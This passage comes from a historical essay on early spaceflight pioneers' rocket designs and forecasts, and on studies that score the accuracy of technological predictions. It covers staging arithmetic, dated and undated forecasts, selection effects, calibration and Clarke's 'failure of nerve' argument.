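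Oberth (1923), in *Rockets in Planetary Space*, set out to prove that space rockets were possible, and he saw that this did not require an exact forecast of their performance. If a rocket could reach the required height even with an unfavourable assumed exhaust velocity, a real one would surely reach it too. Using unfavourable assumptions in this way is a good method for forecasting feasibility.

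*The Problem of Space Travel* (Noordung, 1995), NASA's edition of a 1929 book by an Austrian engineer, describes the designs that Oberth reached in this way. A large rocket burning alcohol and oxygen carried a smaller one burning hydrogen and oxygen. Alcohol gave a slower exhaust than liquid hydrogen but is much denser, so the lower rocket could be compact and push through the thick air near the ground. To save weight, Oberth designed very thin tanks and relied on the pressure inside to keep them stiff. The Atlas rocket that put the American astronaut John Glenn into orbit in 1962 had tanks of this kind.

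| | Tsiolkovsky, 1903 | Goddard, 1919 | Oberth, 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | Smokeless powder | Alcohol and oxygen, then hydrogen and oxygen |
| Exhaust velocity | 5.7 km/s | 2.1 km/s after allowing for casing | 1.5 to 1.7 km/s, then 3.8 to 4.2 km/s |
| Basis for that figure | Heat of the reaction | Experiment | Deliberately cautious estimate |
| Stages | One | Up to nine | Two |
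| Weight at launch | 7 tons for each ton that escapes the Earth | 602 pounds for each pound that escapes | 300 tonnes for a ship with one observer |

The Soviet rocket that launched Yuri Gagarin in 1961 weighed a little less than Oberth's 300 tonnes. The match was partly luck, since the rocket burned kerosene and its capsule was far heavier than anything Oberth had in mind.

### What staging adds

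In 1914, Goddard patented a rocket that carries a smaller rocket. The gain is easiest to see by comparing rockets made of the same materials. Suppose each weighs 100 tons at launch, carries 1 ton of cargo and expels its exhaust at 3 kilometres per second. Of the other 99 tons, nine-tenths is propellant and one-tenth is tanks and engines.

Built as a single stage, the rocket burns 89.1 tons of propellant and ends up weighing 10.9 tons. Its mass ratio is 9.2, so it gains 6.6 kilometres per second, well short of the 8 it needs for orbit.

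Now suppose the builder divides the same fuel and metal, 99 tons in all, into a lower stage of 90 tons and an upper stage of 9. The lower stage burns 81 tons, which takes the whole rocket from 100 tons to 19, a mass ratio of 5.3, and adds 5 kilometres per second. The rocket then drops 9 tons of empty tank and engine. The upper stage starts at 10 tons, burns 8.1 and finishes at 1.9, for the same mass ratio and another 5 kilometres per second. The total is 10 kilometres per second, enough for orbit with some left over for gravity and air resistance.

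| How the rocket sheds its empty weight | Total gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Not at all (one stage) | 6.6 km/s |
| Two stages | 10.0 km/s |
| Three stages | 11.0 km/s |
| Continuously, as the fuel burns | 12.4 km/s |

Goddard used the continuous case as his ideal. The only change to the rocket equation in that case is to multiply the exhaust velocity by propellant's share of the discarded weight, which here gives 3 × 0.9 × ln 100, or 12.4. He calculated that five large stages could match this ideal for a weight ratio of 40, and nine for a ratio of 600. But most of the benefit comes from going from one stage to two, and every added stage needs another engine that must start in flight. The Saturn V, which launched Apollo 11, had three stages.

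### What they foresaw about the journey

The founders were right about much more than fuel and stages. Tsiolkovsky wrote that a rocket climbing at a slant could become a permanent observatory circling the Earth above the atmosphere. He explained that people aboard would be weightless from the moment the engine stopped, whether the rocket was rising or falling. Many novelists wrongly had their travellers grow lighter hour by hour, and Carter shows that the Austrian writer Max Valier corrected this mistake in a story. Tsiolkovsky also suggested spinning discs to sense a change of direction and a plate in the exhaust to control rotation. Goddard flew a rocket with gyroscope-controlled vanes in its exhaust in April 1932, and the V-2 used graphite exhaust vanes.

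Goddard estimated the danger of meteors in a page of arithmetic. Assuming they were 250 miles apart on average and moving at 30 miles per second, he found that one would hit a one-foot sphere on its way to the Moon about once in 80 million trips. Popular writers were less careful. Practical Mechanics (1939) said the main difficulty would be the asteroid belt, not engineering, although the belt lies beyond Mars. It also gave the escape velocity as 4.9 miles per second, which is roughly the speed of a low orbit.

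Some enthusiasts overestimated the dangers of weightlessness. The British rocket writer Kenneth Gatland reported that biologists doubted whether a person could stay conscious for long without gravity, and that many expected paralysis or even death. Gatland (1947), in *Rocket Propulsion*, therefore described a cabin that would spin to replace gravity. In August 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov spent a day in orbit without a spinning cabin. He felt sick but could work, eat and sleep.

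Several of them also shared Fred Hoyle's belief that a trip to the Moon would probably need atomic power. Gatland, more careful than most, wrote that a chemical rocket could make the trip if it was massive enough and had several stages, which is a fair description of the Saturn V.

Some of the founders considered sending machines first. Goddard's Moon rocket was to carry only flash powder, and Oberth planned a small instrument rocket before his crewed ship. The British Interplanetary Society went straight to designing a Moon ship for a crew. The journalist Harry Harper, a member, found the society's experts divided after the war. In *Flights into the Future Pt. 02*, an essay of about 1946 that a blog reprinted in 2012, he reported that some wanted a pilotless shot first and others preferred to "go the whole hog". Harper favoured the pilotless shot, and pilotless flights did come first. *Pioneers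 of Rocket Technology* (1965) lists the Soviet probes to the Moon and towards Venus, and the flights with animals aboard, that preceded Gagarin's flight. Hardly anyone in this group foresaw how much useful work uncrewed satellites would do, from relaying telephone calls to watching the weather.

### Forecasts without a date

Most of the founders avoided naming a year. Tsiolkovsky called spaceflight a "still distant goal". Hohmann thought its final success "cannot be doubted" if engineers perfected the means they already had. Robert Esnault-Pelterie, a French aircraft designer, was emphatic in January 1928 that people would "eventually" fly to the Moon, according to the newspaper report *Flying to the Moon*. All three were right, but because they gave no dates, they could not have been proved wrong. Valier, who wrote a popular version of Oberth's book, worked on rocket cars and is not remembered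 for predicting a date. He died in 1930 when an oxygen tank exploded during an experiment.

Goddard gave no year either, but he implied a short wait. He ended his 1919 treatise by saying that "it remains only to perform certain necessary preliminary experiments" before a rocket could carry instruments to any height. He spent the rest of his life on those experiments. According to *To the Moon in Two Days!*, a newspaper report of December 1936, an American rocket of 1935, evidently one of his, ran out of fuel at 7,500 feet. No instruments escaped the Earth until January 1959, when a Soviet probe flew past the Moon.

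Harper gave a sequence instead of a date: instrument rockets, then a pilotless flight to the Moon, then short flights with a crew, then a landing. He got the order right, but he also passed on a faulty calculation. His experts believed that a V-2 could carry a small second rocket in place of its warhead and send it to the Moon. The V-2 reached about 1.6 kilometres per second, so the second rocket would have had to add another 9.6. With the V-2's exhaust velocity, that requires a mass ratio of about 120, so the tanks, engine and signal lamp of a one-ton second rocket could have weighed only about 8 kilograms in total. Enthusiasts could be as careless with the rocket equation as Campbell was, though they underestimated the rocket needed and he overestimated it.

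### Forecasts with a date

The dated forecasts can be scored if the event is clear. Simanaitis (2012) dates the first man-made object on the Moon, the Soviet probe Luna 2, to 1959 and Gagarin's flight to 1961.

P. E. Cleator made the boldest claim. In 1936 he wrote, as Carter quotes him, that a trip to the Moon was "actually possible to-day". Goddard's *Liquid-Propellant Rocket Development* (1936) reported that the engine he had chosen for his flights produced at most 289 pounds of thrust, whereas the Saturn V's first stage produced about 7.5 million. Cleator could defend his claim as a forecast of feasibility, since no law of physics ruled out the trip, but it did not become possible for another generation.

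Three years later, in July 1939, his society was more careful. The newspaper report *Voyage to Moon* quotes it as saying that if it could spend "10 to 15 years" on ground experiments, with all the money and apparatus it needed, it could start building its Moon ship "with complete confidence". Nobody supplied the money, so the forecast was never properly tested. The plan to build "our present design" looks doubtful anyway. That ship burned solid fuel, and io9's *The Union Jack on the Moon* gives the minimum load as 1,000 tons. At the best exhaust velocity Goddard had measured, that load would have brought back about one ton from the Moon, including the crew, their cabin and any casing still attached, whereas the Apollo capsule alone weighed five tons.

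Gatland expected pilots to make short journeys into space. He wrote that military research would almost certainly get that far "if a proper international authority has not emerged within, say, five to ten years". Grammatically, the five to ten years apply to the emergence of the authority, not to the flight. If he also meant them for the flight, he was a few years too early.

He also described a design by two other members, R. A. Smith and H. E. Ross, who were convinced that an enlarged V-2 could "to-day" carry a person 200 miles up. Their figures are sound. Propellant made up 17.2 of the rocket's 20.9 tons, which gives a mass ratio of 5.6. With the V-2's exhaust velocity, and after subtracting the loss to gravity over 148 seconds, the top speed comes to about 4,500 miles per hour, close to the 4,700 they had calculated. The British government received the plan but did not build the rocket.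 In May 1961 Alan Shepard made a similar flight, to 116 miles, on an American missile descended from the V-2.

Other people were willing to name a number:

- Edward Bowen, a radar scientist in Australia, expected in September 1945 that radar would be powerful enough to reach the Moon and the Sun "in the next five years", according to *Radar to Planets* (1945). The US Army picked up an echo from the Moon four months later. An echo from the Sun took until 1959.
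- R. C. Wood, an English clergyman and amateur astronomer, gave the Americans "10 years or less" in January 1949 to send a rocket to the Moon and get it back. *Rocket to Moon Forecast* adds that he thought atomic energy had removed the last obstacle.
- Hugh Dryden, who directed American government research on aeronautics, said in 1953 that travel to the Moon was attainable in the next fifty years.
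- The Harvard astronomer Donald Menzel said in May 1957 that spaceships could possibly reach the Moon "within five years", according to *Menzel, Whipple Say Rocket Could Reach*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Event used to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberth, 1923 | Space machines may be profitable "within a few decades" | First commercial communications satellite, 1965 | About right |
| Cleator, 1936 | Trip to the Moon "possible to-day" | Apollo 11, 1969 | 33 years too early |
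| British Interplanetary Society, 1939 | Start building a Moon ship after "10 to 15 years" of funded tests | Contract for the Apollo lander, 1962 | 8 to 13 years too early, but without the funds |
| Bowen, 1945 | Radar able to reach the Moon within five years | Echo from the Moon, January 1946 | Right, but more than 4 years too cautious |
| Smith and Ross, 1947 | A person to 200 miles "to-day" | First people in space, 1961 | 14 years too early |
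| Gatland, 1947 | Pilots in space in five to ten years, on one reading | First people in space, 1961 | 4 to 9 years too early |
| Wood, 1949 | Rocket to the Moon and back in ten years | Soviet probe circles the Moon and returns, 1968 | Nearly 10 years too early |
| Dryden, 1953 | Travel to the Moon within fifty years | Apollo 11, 1969 | Right, but 34 years too cautious |
| Menzel, 1957 | Spaceships to the Moon within five years | Luna 2, 1959, or Apollo 11, 1969 | Right for a probe, 7 years too early for people |

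Several of these results depend on which event the forecast is measured against. Wood, for example, missed by only eight months if a one-way trip counts. Some forecasts were too early and others too late, and the two largest errors are almost the same size. Cleator spoke as if a sound principle meant that a working machine was close. Dryden knew the machines well, but he could not have known in 1953 that two governments would soon be racing to the Moon.

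Forecasters with good records also made mistakes. Harry Guggenheim, whose family's foundation had paid for much of Goddard's work, told the American Rocket Society in the 1950s that rockets would carry mail and cargo across the Atlantic within five years, and passengers soon afterwards. Time reports him saying that in forty years of forecasting aviation he had tended to be too conservative. In 1927, for example, he had predicted that airliners would fly at 300 miles per hour within a generation. This time he was far too optimistic, and no transatlantic rocket mail service has ever started.

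### The bill, and who paid it

The pioneers were much worse at estimating costs than at physics. Noordung reports that Oberth expected a ship for one observer to cost a little over a million marks (about $240,000 at the 1920s exchange rate) and to make about a hundred flights. A larger ship would carry two tonnes into orbit for 50,000 to 60,000 marks per flight, or six to seven dollars a kilogram, whereas the Saturn V cost roughly a thousand dollars a kilogram. In 1945 the British Interplanetary Society planned to raise £200,000 to build a spaceship, but Apollo cost some 30,000 times as much. A 1959 article that Behind the Black quotes put the cost of developing a single large NASA engine at over $200 million.

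These estimates seem to cover only the cost of building the finished machine, as if a spaceship were a large aeroplane that a workshop could build from drawings. Most of the money in a real programme is spent during the earlier years of development, when engines explode on test stands and rockets fail in flight.

Goddard's career shows how much a small workshop could achieve. His first liquid-fuel rocket travelled 184 feet in March 1926, at about 60 miles per hour. By December 1930 one of his rockets had reached 2,000 feet, and in 1935 another passed 700 miles per hour. He did this with a few assistants and a 30-by-55-foot shop in New Mexico, on grants from the Smithsonian, Clark University, the Guggenheim foundation and the Carnegie Institution. The flights stopped for two years when the Depression interrupted his funding.

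Carter quotes Arthur C. Clarke's comparison of Goddard's work with the German rocket station at Peenemünde. Clarke put the cost of Goddard's initial research at about $11,000 and the German investment at £35 million, more than ten thousand times as much. The comparison slightly favors Goddard because it leaves out the much larger grants he received later, but the gap is too wide for them to matter. The results also differed widely, with the V-2 climbing to 56 miles in October 1942.

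Oberth was the one pioneer who foresaw that the money for rockets would come from their use as weapons, and this was the best forecast of use that any of the pioneers made. In 1929 Willy Ley asked him whether anyone would need rockets to carry mail over five hundred kilometres. Oberth replied that there would be a need for rockets that carried "a thousand pounds of dynamite" that far. Fifteen years later the V-2 was carrying about twice that load some 320 kilometres.

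Goddard had noticed the same possibility in 1919, when he wrote that the range of a small rocket compared well with the best artillery. Yet the enthusiasts' plans for reaching the Moon mostly relied on grants, subscriptions and scientific committees. Gatland was an exception in expecting military research to put the first pilots into space. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a missile built to carry a hydrogen bomb. Fortune's *The Early Space Age* (1959) described space as a test of how well two rival societies could mobilise their industries.

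### Did the forecasts help to bring spaceflight about?

If the enthusiasts' forecasts helped bring about spaceflight, their success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because they were partly forecasting their own influence. The best case that they had such influence begins with Oberth's book. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, it led to Valier's popular version, which inspired rocket clubs across Germany. Linda Hall Library's *Hermann Oberth* dates the most important of these, the German rocket society, to June 1927 and records that Wernher von Braun joined in 1930, at eighteen. Two years later he was working for the army. He went on to lead the engineering of the V-2 and then to design the Saturn V.

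Winter finds similar links elsewhere. Sergei Korolev, who led the design of the rocket that launched Sputnik, learned his trade in a Soviet rocket group. Members of the American Rocket Society developed a cooled liquid-fuel engine and founded the company Reaction Motors to build more. Winter also credits the societies' articles, lectures and films with persuading millions of people that space travel was possible.

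There are also several arguments against this. Tsiolkovsky published first, but hardly anyone outside Russia could read his article, and it had little effect on rocket research abroad. Goddard published little after he was ridiculed in 1920, so most of his achievements stayed unknown until much later, according to the National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*. Winter judges that Goddard's technical influence was minimal for the same reason. Carter suggests that science fiction may have delayed public acceptance, because people had known the Moon rocket as a fantasy for so long. Publicity also did direct harm when public indignation after a noisy test in 1929 pushed Goddard out of Massachusetts.

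The German army paid for the V-2 because it wanted a long-range weapon, not because it believed in spaceflight. During the war the Gestapo briefly arrested von Braun, apparently for thinking about spaceships instead of the war.

The forecasts probably had more effect on who built the rockets than on who paid for them. When the German and Soviet governments wanted large rockets, they found young engineers who had already spent years on liquid fuels because they hoped to reach the planets. Without those engineers, the work would have started later or gone more slowly, though nobody can say by how many years. An army that wanted a missile badly enough would have trained other people, but they might not have kept pressing for a satellite and a Moon ship once the missile worked, as von Braun and Korolev both did.

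## How accurate were the forecasts when they are counted and not picked?

A collection of bad predictions shows that eminent people were sometimes wrong, but not how often. To find that out, researchers have to gather forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then count the hits and misses. A few have done this for technology in general.

### Which forecasts people remember

Compilers of foolish quotations draw mainly on sceptics who were wrong, and mostly leave out sceptics who were right and enthusiasts who were wrong. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people remember some forecasts and forget others. Suppose 500 sceptics and 500 enthusiasts make forecasts about new machines, and half of each group are right. A compiler who collects only the mistaken sceptics will have 250 quotations and the impression that sceptics are always wrong, although the two groups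 did equally well.

A typical list of wrong predictions, published by the business news site Quartz, includes the blunt sentence about flying machines that Kelvin probably never said. Its writer stresses that such predictions "were not made by fools". That is true, but the choice of quotations almost guarantees it, because few readers would care that an unknown person was wrong about aeroplanes.

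Mistaken enthusiasts are easier to forget than mistaken sceptics. Marginal Revolution's *Early thoughts on aviation* (2017) reports that as early as 1928 *Popular Mechanics* predicted a car that would turn into a helicopter. Most commentators preferred the autogyro, which has an unpowered rotor and needs a short run to take off. In 1971 the writer Isaac Asimov still had hopes for vertical take-off machines.

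Sceptics who were right get even less attention. William Ogburn's restrained 1946 book on aviation was "little noticed at the time", according to *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*. Simon Newcomb was right that dynamite would not bring rain to Texas, but people remember him for doubting the aeroplane.

Selective quotation can also distort one person's record. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* prints Wilbur Wright's joke about his forecast that people would not fly for fifty years. His 1901 estimate of the power a flying machine would need was far more accurate, but it makes a poor anecdote.

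Lists of successful predictions have the opposite fault. SF Encyclopedia gives many examples, such as Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway* (1948), which warned of metal fatigue in aircraft shortly before several crashed because of it. But the entry concludes that the list "proves very little", because a dozen predictions failed for every one that came true. A commenter in the online discussion *Futurism's Track Record* suggests choosing past predictions systematically instead.

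### Wise's count

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (George Wise, 1976) is the count that best fits the period. It compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened later. It covered 1,556 predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a review of research on expert forecasting.

Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. A forecaster with no insight would be right much less than half the time, because someone who predicts a particular invention is choosing among many possible futures. However, Wise's rule was generous about dates, since it gave credit to predictions still "in the process of fulfilment" in 1976, at least 36 years after they were made.

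Wise also found that predictions of no change were as accurate as predictions of change. This is the best evidence that sceptics, who predicted no change, were wrong less often than lists of foolish quotations suggest.

Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical knowledge and unrelated to knowledge of the particular subject. Armstrong, describing the same study, reports that people with experience in the relevant field did a little better than outsiders. Wise's own summary deserves more weight, but the disagreement is small. If half of the 1,556 predictions came from experts and all were independent, an expert advantage of much more than five percentage points would probably have shown up.

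Armstrong goes further and advises clients to hire the cheapest expert. Much of his evidence concerns share prices and psychiatric patients, which are poor guides to how well experts forecast technology. Still, the dates people predicted for flight back in 1901 fit the pattern. Wilbur Wright knew far more about flying than H. G. Wells but was no better at predicting when it would happen.

Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. Chanute, for example, was right that humans would fly but mostly wrong about how many people an aeroplane would carry.

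The study covers only American predictions, so it leaves out Wells, Oberth and Tsiolkovsky. Because it covers technology as a whole, it also can't show whether forecasters did better or worse on aircraft than on, say, radio or medicine.

S. C. Gilfillan, an American sociologist who studied invention, had been more hopeful in 1937. In *The Prediction of Invention* he reviewed earlier predictions and argued that informed people could foresee inventions with fair success. A review of selected predictions is weaker evidence than a large count, because the result depends heavily on whose predictions the reviewer includes.

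### Scoring H. G. Wells

Paul Crabtree, a retired US government analyst, scored the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901). His *Discovering the Future* (2008) gives an overall success rate of 60 to 80 per cent. The lower figure covers only the predictions he judged "extremely accurate", according to The Wilson Quarterly, and the higher one adds those that were partly right.

Even the lower figure is above Wise's average, but the comparison favors Wells because Crabtree chose a book that was already famous for its foresight. He calls its record "an amazing achievement". A second judge, or one who didn't know the author's name, might have marked some predictions lower. For example, Wells expected the New York metropolitan area to reach 40 million people, and The Wilson Quarterly gives its population as 19 million. He correctly predicted enormous growth but overestimated the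 population by a factor of about two, so a scorer could reasonably call the prediction a partial hit or a miss.

A percentage score also leaves out what a forecaster failed to mention. According to The Wilson Quarterly, it apparently never occurred to Wells that women might go to work in nearly the same numbers as men. He made no prediction about it, so the omission doesn't lower his score. A simple count also gives every prediction in the book equal weight, including his footnote on the aeroplane's future in transport.

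Crabtree found that most of Wells's misses concerned society and population, which agrees with Wise's result on the effects of technology. In a 1902 lecture, Wells argued that broad trends are predictable even when individual actions are not, much as an insurer can predict how many people will die in a year without knowing which ones. If he was right, the date of the first flight was particularly hard to forecast, because it depended on a handful of people.

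### How much the scoring rules matter

Later studies show how much a success rate can change when only the rule for scoring forecasts changes. One compared psychics with experts in various fields. The account published by the Center for Inquiry (1997), an American organisation that promotes scientific scepticism, counts both full and partial hits. The largest study is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which the firm Bryce Space and Technology produced for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project.

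| Forecasts | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wells's *Anticipations*, scored by Crabtree | 60% extremely accurate | 80% at least partly right |
| Experts in the Center for Inquiry comparison | 16% full hits | 35% full or partial hits |
| 423 long-range forecasts in Mullins | 36% came true near the forecast date | 56% came true at some date |

The experts beat the psychics under both rules, but the difference was statistically significant only under the looser one. Asimov, one of the experts, scored zero. His score is weak evidence of his forecasting ability, because the experts made only about seven predictions each. Someone with a true success rate of 16 per cent would miss all seven about three times in ten.

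Mullins took forecasts from 16 reports, published between 1964 and 2000, that made forecasts at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range, the event had to fall inside it. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 152 passed this test and another 84 came true too early or too late.

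The firm estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every forecasting method did better than guessing. The figures don't support that for expert opinion, which succeeded in only 10 of 58 cases, or 17 per cent. The statistical test showed only that experts were not clearly worse than chance. Nearly all of their forecasts came from a single 1964 study, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. Forecasts that extended measured trends did much better, at 49 per cent.

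The firm also found that forecasters were as likely to give a date too early as too late, but this finding needs a similar caution. It covers only events that have happened, because only they have a date to compare with the forecast. It therefore leaves out predictions that never came true, such as a million private aeroplanes in America by 1945, even though they were far too optimistic. An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), also found errors in both directions. It found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

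Subject matter affects the average too. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute in New York, published a list of a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge them. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but in every other field fewer than about half were. The same two forecasters would have scored much higher with more forecasts about computers and fewer about new materials. Mullins tested a different set of 32 forecasts from the same book and judged 12 of them correct.

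### Twenty-two forecasts scored

The table scores twenty-two forecasts of flight and spaceflight separately on feasibility, date and use. A dash means the forecaster made no scorable claim of that kind. A date is right if the event happened within the stated time, even long before the limit. A dated forecast about performance, numbers or services, such as Parlin's, counts under use.

| Forecast | Feasibility | Date | Use |
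|---|---|---|---|
| Le Conte, 1888: a man-carrying machine is physically impossible | Wrong | – | – |
| Chanute, 1894: people will probably fly, in small machines | Right | Too vague | Partly right |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: not for fifty years | Right | Too late | – |
| Wells, 1901: very probably before 1950; of use in war, but not much in transport | Right | Right | Partly right |
| Kelvin, 1902: no aeroplane will ever be practically successful | – | – | Wrong |
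| *New York Times*, 1903: one million to ten million years | – | Too late | – |
| Newcomb, 1906: no long-distance flight with known materials and machinery | Wrong | – | – |
| Newcomb, 1908: aircraft cannot compete with ships and railways | – | – | Partly right |
| Pickering, 1908: no large passenger aircraft across the Atlantic | – | – | Wrong |
| Hicks, 1920: 300 mph by 1930; armies and navies unnecessary | – | – | Partly right |
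| Parlin, 1930: a million private aeroplanes in America by 1945 | – | – | Wrong |
| Goddard, 1919: a rocket can leave the Earth, after preliminary experiments | Right | Too vague | – |
| *New York Times*, 1920: a rocket cannot work in a vacuum | Wrong | – | – |
| Oberth, 1923–1929: space rockets will work, cheaply; armies will want rockets | Right | – | Partly right |
| Bickerton, 1926: no explosive has the energy to reach the Moon | Wrong | – | – |
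| Cleator, 1936: a trip to the Moon is possible today | Right | Too early | – |
| Campbell, 1941: a Moon rocket needs a million tons for each pound returned | Wrong | – | – |
| Cherwell, 1943: the German rocket is a hoax, and would waste resources | Wrong | – | Right |
| Wood, 1949: a rocket to the Moon and back within ten years | Right | Too early | – |
| Hoyle, 1950: people will reach the Moon, but hardly within a hundred years | Right | Too late | – |
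| Dryden, 1953: travel to the Moon within fifty years | Right | Right | – |
| Guggenheim, 1950s: transatlantic rocket mail within five years | – | – | Wrong |

Nine of the fifteen forecasts about feasibility were right, but only two of the seven testable dates were. Of the ten forecasts about use, one was fully right and five were partly right.

The number of forecasts with the right date ranges from zero to three out of seven, depending on the scoring rule. Wells and Dryden were right only because they set very distant limits. If those limits are treated as predicted dates, the 30 per cent rule gives Wells a window of 1935 to 1965 and Dryden one of 1988 to 2018, so both fail and no forecast has the right date. The count reaches three if Wells and Dryden are still counted as right and a one-way trip is enough to satisfy Wood's forecast, because his window is then 1956 to 1962, which includes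 the Soviet probe of 1959.

The score for forecasts about use depends on how much credit a partly right forecast gets, and sometimes on when the forecasts are scored. Pickering's forecast about the Atlantic would still have counted as right in 1938, while Parlin's would have counted as wrong at any date so far.

The sceptics and enthusiasts did about equally badly in forecasting the machines' use. Of the four sceptics (Kelvin, Newcomb, Pickering and Cherwell), one was right, one partly right and two wrong. Of the six enthusiasts, four were partly right and two wrong. Ten forecasts are too few to show a difference, but the result is consistent with Wise's finding that predictions of change were no more accurate than predictions of no change.

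The feasibility column is the least informative. Engineers eventually built both aeroplanes and rockets, so only the forecasters who said yes were right. In a table of forecasts about perpetual-motion machines, the sceptics would all be right. The column can show who was right about these two machines, but not whether belief or doubt is generally the better policy.

The table has other selection problems. Its forecasts survive in print, mostly in English, and many are easy to find only because somebody later thought them foolish or prophetic. Forecasters who explained their reasoning are more likely to appear than those who gave no reasons. A few entries rest on a joke or a later recollection. A fairer test would score every forecast about flight published in, say, one magazine over twenty years, using rules set before anyone checked the results.

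### Were the forecasters too sure of themselves?

Calibration is the match between how sure forecasters are and how often they turn out right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy of them should happen. Measuring calibration requires numerical probabilities and many forecasts. None of the twenty-two forecasts in the table came with a numerical probability. Wells wrote "very probably", which might mean 75 per cent to one reader and 95 per cent to another.

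Muehlhauser (2017), in a review of Kahn and Wiener's book for the Open Philanthropy Project, roughly estimates how confident they were in their hundred forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of them, which could mean that they expected that many to come true, or only that they thought that many had a good chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and suggested even-money bets on them, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. This implies that they thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83 per cent likely, yet Albright's panel judged only about 45 per cent of those forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser concludes that the two men were hugely overconfident, though he warns that many of the forecasts were ambiguous.

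A similar estimate is possible for the sceptics of flight and rockets if "impossible" is taken to mean that the speaker is at least 95 per cent sure. A well-calibrated speaker should be wrong on no more than about one such claim in twenty. The table contains six claims that a machine could not work, or did not exist because it would be absurd to build, and all six were wrong. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of all six being wrong would be about 1 in 64 million.

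That figure greatly exaggerates the case against the sceptics. The six claims are about only two kinds of machine, so they are not independent, and they are in the table because people later built those machines. To judge the sceptics' calibration, we would need to know how many other things they called impossible. At a 5 per cent error rate, we would expect six mistakes in 120 such claims. Scientists of the period dismissed many schemes that never worked, including perpetual motion and rain from dynamite, but nobody knows whether these forecasters made closer to 10 such claims or 200.

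The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, offers one way to weigh a wrong "impossible". It squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A sceptic who gives every machine a 5 per cent chance is penalised 0.90 for each one that works and 0.0025 for each one that never does. Someone who always says 50 per cent is penalised 0.25 either way. The sceptic therefore has the lower average penalty if more than about 73 per cent of the machines never work. By this measure, a scientist who was badly wrong about the aeroplane could still have a better overall record than one who always said 50 per cent.

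## Which kinds of reasoning separated the good forecasts from the bad?

The best-known explanation of why forecasters were wrong comes from Arthur C. Clarke, who belonged to the British Interplanetary Society and had a personal interest in seeing its critics refuted. In the two "Hazards of Prophecy" chapters of *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke (1962) divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, what those facts imply. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from what they know but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

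### Nerve and imagination

Clarke treated nearly all the sceptics of flight and rockets as failures of nerve. The intercontinental missile fits that description best. In a House of Lords debate in May 1945, Lord Cherwell correctly worked out in his head that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel. He left his listeners to conclude that it was impracticable because it could carry so little. By December, anyone who knew that an atomic bomb weighed about five tons could have calculated that a rocket to carry one between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 tons for the V-2. American planners shelved long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the large rocket needed to carry the bomb.

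The American and Soviet governments could make the same calculation, but they differed in what they were willing to build. Even here, "failure of nerve" may be too harsh a description of the American decision to wait. Clarke concedes that by the time the Soviet rocket was ready, lighter bombs had made one so large unnecessary as a weapon. Waiting was a defensible military decision, though it helped the Soviet Union launch the first satellite before the United States could.

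Clarke's other examples, Newcomb, Campbell and Bickerton, fit his definition less well, because none of them shrank from a conclusion despite having all the relevant facts. Clarke wrote that Newcomb lacked the courage to face the facts, but also that he did not understand aerodynamics. He blamed Campbell's result on bad assumptions and on not having read Goddard. Bickerton chose nitroglycerine for its violence, although, as Clarke pointed out, kerosene and liquid oxygen hold more energy for their weight. Clarke also overstated how much Newcomb could have looked up, since the Wrights had to discard much of the published data.

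Clarke took his main examples of failed imagination from other subjects. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of, but astronomers later did so with the spectroscope. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mocked the idea of harnessing atomic energy, and five years after his death physicists in Chicago started the first chain reaction.

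The aeroplane and the rocket needed no discovery of that kind. Clarke suggested that Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci could have understood a helicopter or a diesel engine, but not a television set or a nuclear reactor. An aeroplane or a chemical rocket clearly belongs in the first group. Newcomb and Hoyle had plenty of imagination, but they applied it to controlling gravity and to nuclear engines. Failure of imagination better explains some forecasts about performance and use. Dinwiddie, for example, did not foresee the jet engine, and Bush did not foresee how the hydrogen bomb would change the missile.

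### The law about elderly scientists

Old age does not fully explain the sceptics' errors. Clarke's best-known rule is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Several sceptics fit this rule. Kelvin was 77 when he gave his interview, Newcomb was 68 in October 1903, and Bickerton was 84 in 1926. But Octave Chanute, who believed flight was possible, was three years older than Newcomb, and Joseph Le Conte was 71 when Langley's experiments changed his mind.

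Woolley fits Clarke's law least well. He was born on 24 April 1906, according to McCrea's *Richard van der Riet Woolley 1906-1986*, so he was 29 when *Nature* published his review in March 1936. Clarke joked that in astronautics "elderly" means over thirty, and Woolley was about six weeks short of thirty. He was 49 when he said "utter bilge", according to Time's *Utter Bilge?*, but age cannot explain a doubt he had already held for twenty years. These cases can't test the first half of the law, since engineers eventually built both machines.

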